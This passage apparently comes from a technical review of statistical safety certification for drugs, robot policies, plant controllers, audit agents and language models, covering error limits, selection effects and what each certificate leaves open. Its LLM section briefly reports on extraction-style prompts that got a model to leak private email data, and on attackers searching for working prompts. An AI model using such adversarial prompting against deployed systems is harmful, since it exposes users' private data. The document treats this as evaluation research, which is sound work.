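In the drug trial with 400 patients, if α = 10% and the exact binomial limits each have an error probability of 5%, the hospital adopts the drug after 29 or fewer complications, rejects it after 51 or more, and abstains in between. A drug that harms 5% of patients passes 98% of the time. One that harms 8% is also acceptable, but it passes only about a third of the time.

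The hospital can use the full 5% for each limit instead of dividing it between the two, because only one mistake is possible for any given drug. If the drug's true complication rate is above 10%, the mistake is adopting it; otherwise, the mistake is rejecting it.

Tests that report only "pass" or "fail" don't distinguish a bad system from a shortage of data. GS and colleagues ran 12 policies for simulated robots through 10,000 episodes each and required a failure rate of at most 5%. Without added noise, two passed. One of the ten that failed had an observed rate of 4.6% and an upper limit of 5.1%. Its lower limit at the same confidence would be about 4.1%, so the result under the three-way rule would be "abstain". If the observed rate stayed at 4.6%, about 15,000 episodes in total would be enough for a pass, but a tester who extends the test after seeing the first result needs a bound that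 stays valid when results are checked more than once.

### Setting delta from the costs

Lowering δ prevents false go decisions but also blocks more good systems. How low it should be depends on how bad each mistake is compared with keeping the fallback. Suppose that good drugs harm 5% of patients, bad drugs harm just over 10%, and the hospital receives 100 proposals of each kind, with 400 patients per drug. Count each good drug the hospital fails to adopt as a loss of 1. The last three columns show the total loss for different losses per bad drug adopted.

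| δ | Most complications allowed | Bad drugs adopted | Good drugs not adopted | Total if a false go costs 1 | Costs 10 | Costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.7 | 8 | 75 | 750 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5 | 38 | 360 |
| 0.01 | 26 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 8 | 16 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.1 | 27.5 | 28 | 28 | 36 |

The customary 0.05 is the best of these four values if the two mistakes are equally costly. If a false go is 10 times as costly, 0.01 is best, and if it is 100 times as costly, 0.001 is. In general, the hospital should choose the δ that minimises

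(share of bad drugs) × (chance that a bad one passes) × (cost of a false go) + (share of good drugs) × (chance that a good one does not pass) × (cost of not adopting it)

Whoever chooses δ can only guess some of these quantities, but a rough guess is enough to tell whether δ should be nearer 0.05 or 0.001. They must choose it before seeing the results. The fallback matters because if the current drug harms 15% of patients, every month of abstention prolongs that harm.

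Collecting more data can improve the results more than any choice of δ. With 800 patients per drug and δ = 0.001, about 99% of the good drugs pass instead of 72%.

### The chance that an issued certificate is false

As Balaji's simulation showed, most of the certificates that a procedure issues can be false even when δ is small. Doctors who use an approved drug need to know the chance that its certificate is false:

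Pr(false, given certified) = Pr(certified and false) / Pr(certified) ≤ δ / Pr(certified)

Most certification procedures, including Learn then Test, bound only the numerator.

Suppose we try to certify 100 treatment policies, using records of 400 patients for each. Good and bad policies have the same complication rates as the drugs above, and δ is 0.05.

| Good policies among the 100 | Expected true certificates | Expected false certificates | Share of certificates that are false | δ / certification rate |
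|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.0 | 1.8 | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 3.2 | 25% | 38% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 64% | 92% |
| 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 100% | No limit |

The test is equally strict in every row. With only 10 good policies, a quarter of the certificates are false because the other 90 policies tested are bad, and some of them pass. Lowering δ to 0.001 would reduce the false share to about 1%, but only about seven of the ten good policies would pass.

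These bad policies are the hardest kind to detect because they barely exceed the limit. If they harmed 15% of patients instead, fewer than 1 in 10,000 would pass. The hospital does not know how many of its candidates are good or how bad the others are, but it can count the certificates it has issued. If it has issued 13 for 100 candidates, it can estimate that at most about 38% of those certificates are false.

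### Certifying a training set

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) certify the data a policy learns from. They start with recorded runs of simulated robots, some safe and some not. A run is unsafe if its total penalties, for example for speeding or entering hazardous areas, exceed a set limit. The method has four steps.

1. A labeller compares pairs of short clips and picks the safer one, and a model learns from these choices to score whole runs. (In the experiments, the benchmark's own cost function acted as the labeller.)
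2. The labeller also answers yes or no for 200 randomly chosen runs: did this run exceed the budget?
3. A fixed-sequence scan uses these 200 answers to look for a score threshold at which at most a share α of the selected runs are unsafe. If none passes, the method returns a cautious selection without a certificate.
4. A new policy learns to imitate the selected runs.

With α = 25% and δ = 0.10, the method issued certificates on 4 of 15 tasks. In further tests at α = 5%, it issued none, largely because there were too few labels. The first threshold keeps the top 15% of runs, so only about 30 of the 200 labels are for runs above it. Even if all 30 are safe, the upper limit on the unsafe share is about 7%, which is above α.

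The trained policies kept their average cost within the budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, compared with 2 of 15 for policies that imitated all the runs. Eight of those 12 had no certificate, so a refusal to issue a certificate was only weak evidence here that the policy would be unsafe.

Haroon and Fleming also measured how often certificates were false, which is possible in a benchmark because the true label of every run is known. They drew about 6,000 new sets of 200 labels for each task. Some of the results, again with α = 25% and δ = 0.10, follow.

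| Task | Draws that gave a certificate | Draws that gave a false certificate | Share of certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 4.2% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

The theorem held on every task, since at most 10% of draws produced a false certificate. Yet all 283 certificates on PointGoal2 and all 25 on Ant were false. On those two tasks, every selection the method could certify was more than 25% unsafe, so a certificate could come only from a sample that made a selection look safer than it was.

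A developer has one sample of labels and cannot repeat the draw 6,000 times. Haroon and Fleming therefore use the same 200 labels to estimate how often the procedure would issue a certificate, and divide δ by a cautious version of that estimate. The resulting bound was correct in all 24 cases where at least a tenth of draws gave a certificate. It failed in most of the cases where certificates were rarer, because the estimated rate was too high. On Ant, the estimate averaged 6% when the real rate was about 1%. Estimating the chance of a false certificate directly from the labels that produced it is a more obvious approach, but it did far worse. That estimate averaged 4% when the real figure was 43%, because the procedure issues a certificate precisely when the sample looks cleaner than the data.

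### From safe data to a safe policy

A certificate for the training data does not bound the risk of the policy trained on it. On Swimmer, a task with a simulated swimming robot, the fallback selected runs without a certificate, but only 14.5% of them were unsafe, which met the 25% limit. The policy trained on them still had an average cost of 58.9, against a budget of 20. A larger selection from the same data gave a policy with a cost of 14.6, so the cautious selection had probably left out runs that the policy needed. Even when trained only on safe runs, policies exceeded the budget on 3 of 20 tasks.

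A selection with many unsafe runs can also produce a policy whose average cost is well within budget. On Ant, policies trained on selections that were 35% to 40% unsafe had average costs of 1 to 5, against a budget of 20. Imitation averages over many runs, and the unsafe ones had little effect on this task.

To certify the policies themselves, Haroon and Fleming ran each one for 2,000 new episodes and applied the empirical Bernstein bound to its average cost. They trained five policies per task, from different random starting points, and all five met the budget with δ = 0.10 on 10 of the 15 tasks. An episode's cost could reach 1,000, so the bound's range term is 3.5 after 2,000 episodes. After 100 episodes it would be about 71, so no policy could have met a budget of 20 or 25. Testing every policy also mattered, because on PointCircle1 the five had an average cost of 21 against a budget of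 25, but one of them averaged 59.

### A false-go rate measured in simulation

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) applies a three-way rule to controllers for industrial plants and tests it on simulations of a paper mill and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical-plant benchmark. A "deployment contract" lists the noise, delays and disturbances that a controller must handle, and the controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of those conditions.

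The method first searches for conditions near the boundary between success and failure. A neural network turns the results into a risk estimate for the policy. A conformal step then uses 500 other policies, whose safety is already known, to compute a margin. The rule approves the policy if the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%, and rejects it if the estimate alone is above 5%. Otherwise it abstains, and a conventional controller runs the plant.

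Of the policies that the rule approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of the other certification methods. The rule gave a definite answer for 88.6% of policies, compared with 79.8%. When it could not abstain, the share of approved policies that were unsafe rose to 16.4%.

The false-go rate of 4.4% is the share of approved policies that are unsafe. The accompanying theorem instead bounds the joint probability that the rule approves a policy and the policy is unsafe, which it limits to 10%. The measurement is consistent with the theorem, because the joint probability is 4.4% times the approval rate and so must be below 10%. But the theorem does not guarantee a false-go rate of 4.4%, or even of 10%, because it only limits that rate to 10% divided by the approval rate. Jang and colleagues report how often the rule gave a definite answer, but not how often that answer was to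 deploy. That limit would be 11% if every definite answer were an approval, and a third if the rule approved only 30% of policies.

The rule can approve a policy only if the conformal margin is at most 5 percentage points. If 50 or more of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe and have a risk estimate below 95%, the margin exceeds that limit and the rule cannot approve any new policy, however good it looks.

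The guarantee also requires the new policy to be exchangeable with the calibration policies, which came from 18 combinations of training settings and 28 random seeds. A company that trains many policies and submits the best one breaks this assumption. The false-go rate also rose when the simulated conditions differed from the contract, to 7.2% at a 10% difference and 19.4% at a 30% difference. Regular recalibration lowered the rate at 30% to 9.2%.

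Abstaining also carries risk. In the same tests, two conventional controllers had false-go rates of 22.3% and 11.2%. The fallback is a more cautious version of the second controller, so an operator should test it under the same contract before relying on it.

### Choosing among candidates

Selection causes further trouble when a hospital tests many policies and reports only the best. Suppose all 100 candidates are bad, with complication rates just above 10%, and each has its own 400 patients. The best will typically have about 26 complications (6.5%), and its upper limit at δ = 0.05 will be about 9%. The chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 97%.

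The Bonferroni correction, which here divides δ by 100, keeps this chance at or below 5%, even if the hospital evaluates all the candidates on the same records. To pass, the best candidate can then have at most 21 complications instead of 29, and a good policy passes 65% of the time instead of 98%.

That correction explains why the policy that GS and colleagues observed failing 4.6% of the time did not pass. They tested each policy under nine noise settings and divided the error probability by nine, so that all nine limits would hold together with 90% confidence. Without the correction, the policy's upper limit would have been about 4.9%, just under the 5% limit. A buyer who wants to know the full range of noise in which the policy is safe needs the correction, but one who had decided in advance to use the policy only without noise could have skipped it.

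When there are too many candidates for a correction like this, one can instead choose a candidate using one part of the data and test it once on the rest, as in high-confidence policy improvement. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents whose work people partly review. The agents audited patient records, for example to check whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence in each answer. Answers with confidence above a threshold were accepted, and the rest went to a human reviewer. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on 375 cases and tested it on another 375. They wanted at least 76% of final answers to be correct, and assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time.

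Fifteen of the 16 agents qualified, meaning the 95% lower limit on their share of correct answers was at least 76%. The lower limits were typically about 3 percentage points below the estimates. GLM-5.2 failed because its lower limit was 72.5%, although its estimate was 76.2%. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only by sending every case to a reviewer, so its certificate depended entirely on the assumption about reviewers.

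Over a range of targets, only 46% of the thresholds chosen to hit the target exactly on the first half of the data also met it on the second half. Aiming 5 percentage points above the target on the first half raised this to 95% but required more human review.

A certificate also allows a more useful comparison of models than accuracy alone. Without review, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of the cases used to choose thresholds, but GPT-5.4 needed reviewers for 39.2% of cases to qualify, while Sonnet 5 needed them for only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

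But a hospital that tests all 16 agents and then picks one is again selecting among candidates. Correcting for that by dividing the 5% error probability by 16 would widen the typical margin from about 3 points to about 5. By a normal approximation, GPT-5.6-Luna and MiniMax-M3 would then no longer qualify.

### Sampled bounds on harmful language-model outputs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one harmless answer to a dangerous request does not show that the next will be harmless. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, for one model at one temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are).

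In the main experiments, each setting had a budget of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). None of the sampled responses was harmful, and the 95% intervals for the harmful-response rate had upper limits ranging from 3.8% to 28.4%. The limits differ only because the number of responses differed. By the exact binomial formula, the lowest limit corresponds to about 95 responses and the highest to about 11. Certifying a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless responses, the same as the number of clean runs the delivery robot needed, and the result would still cover only one prompt.

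Nazeri and colleagues also compute lower bounds by searching for harmful responses and adding up their exact probabilities under the model. Unlike a limit estimated from samples, this bound has no chance of being wrong, because the total probability of all harmful responses is at least that of the ones found. In one setting, the lower bound was about 6 in 10 million, while the upper limit from sampling was 4.9%. A developer with a risk limit of 1 in 10 million should refuse to deploy that model for that prompt. A developer with a limit of 1% can only abstain and take more samples. A lower bound can never justify deployment, however small, because the search may have missed most of the harmful responses.

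Both bounds depend on the test's criterion for harm. In three of the experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. A refusal that mentioned one of them would therefore count as harmful, while dangerous advice that contained none of them would not.

Certifying prompts one at a time is impractical for a system that answers many different questions. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing a population of prompts. A program draws independent prompts from that population, records whether each response is acceptable, and computes exact binomial limits on the acceptable rate. With 95% confidence, the small model Qwen-3 (4B) revealed private email information in at least 24% of cases under prompts designed to extract it. Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the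 time for right turns in the rain.

Both results would justify refusing to deploy under any reasonable risk limit for those uses. A good result would be harder to rely on, because real users may write prompts that the program would rarely or never produce. Attackers would differ from the program even more, because they search for a prompt that works instead of drawing one at random.

### Matching the certificate to the decision

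None of these certificates covers every step between the test data and a deployed system, and they leave different steps uncovered.

| Work | What the certificate covers | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haroon and Fleming | The share of unsafe runs in a training set | 200 yes-or-no labels | How the trained policy behaves |
| Jang and colleagues | How often a rule approves an unsafe policy from a pool | 500 calibration policies | Whether one particular approved policy is safe |
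| GS and colleagues | One fixed policy in a simulator with stated noise | 10,000 episodes per setting | Other noise and the real world |
| Chatrath and colleagues | An agent and its reviewers on one kind of case | 375 test cases | Whether reviewers are right 90% of the time |
| Nazeri and colleagues | One model's answers to one prompt | About 11 to 95 responses in the main experiments | Every other prompt |
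| Chaudhary and colleagues | A model's answers to a defined population of prompts | Independent random prompts | Prompts that real users write |

A certificate can stop holding when conditions differ slightly from those of the test. One robot policy that GS and colleagues certified without noise also passed when they added noise to its actions, with an observed failure rate of about 3%. When they added the same level of noise to its sensors as well, it failed in 68% of episodes. The certificate is therefore useful to a buyer only if they know how noisy the real sensors are.

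Certificates can also be tight for one quantity and useless for another. After 10,000 episodes, the same policy's failure rate was known to within about half a percentage point, but the lower limit on its average reward was about −278, compared with an observed average of about 22. The reward limit came from Hoeffding's inequality, and its margin of 300 corresponds to a possible reward range of about 20,000.

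When a decision depends on several certificates, their error probabilities add up. For the audit agents, a hospital could replace the assumption about reviewers with a measurement. If reviewers were right in 90 of 100 checked cases, the 95% lower limit on their accuracy would be about 84%. GPT-5.6-Luna would then fail, because it qualifies only if reviewers are right at least 89% of the time, while GPT-5.5 would still pass, because it needs only 66%. The chance that either this limit or the one in the agent's certificate is wrong would be up to 10%, or up to 5% if the hospital computes each with an error probability of 2.5%. The checked cases should be ones that the agent sent for review, because these are likely to be harder than average.

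Chatrath and colleagues tie each certificate to a particular version of the agent, its tools and its population of cases. If a supplier updates the agent, the hospital has to run the new version on the test cases before it can rely on the certificate again. If the supplier has used the earlier test results to improve the agent, the hospital needs new cases as well.
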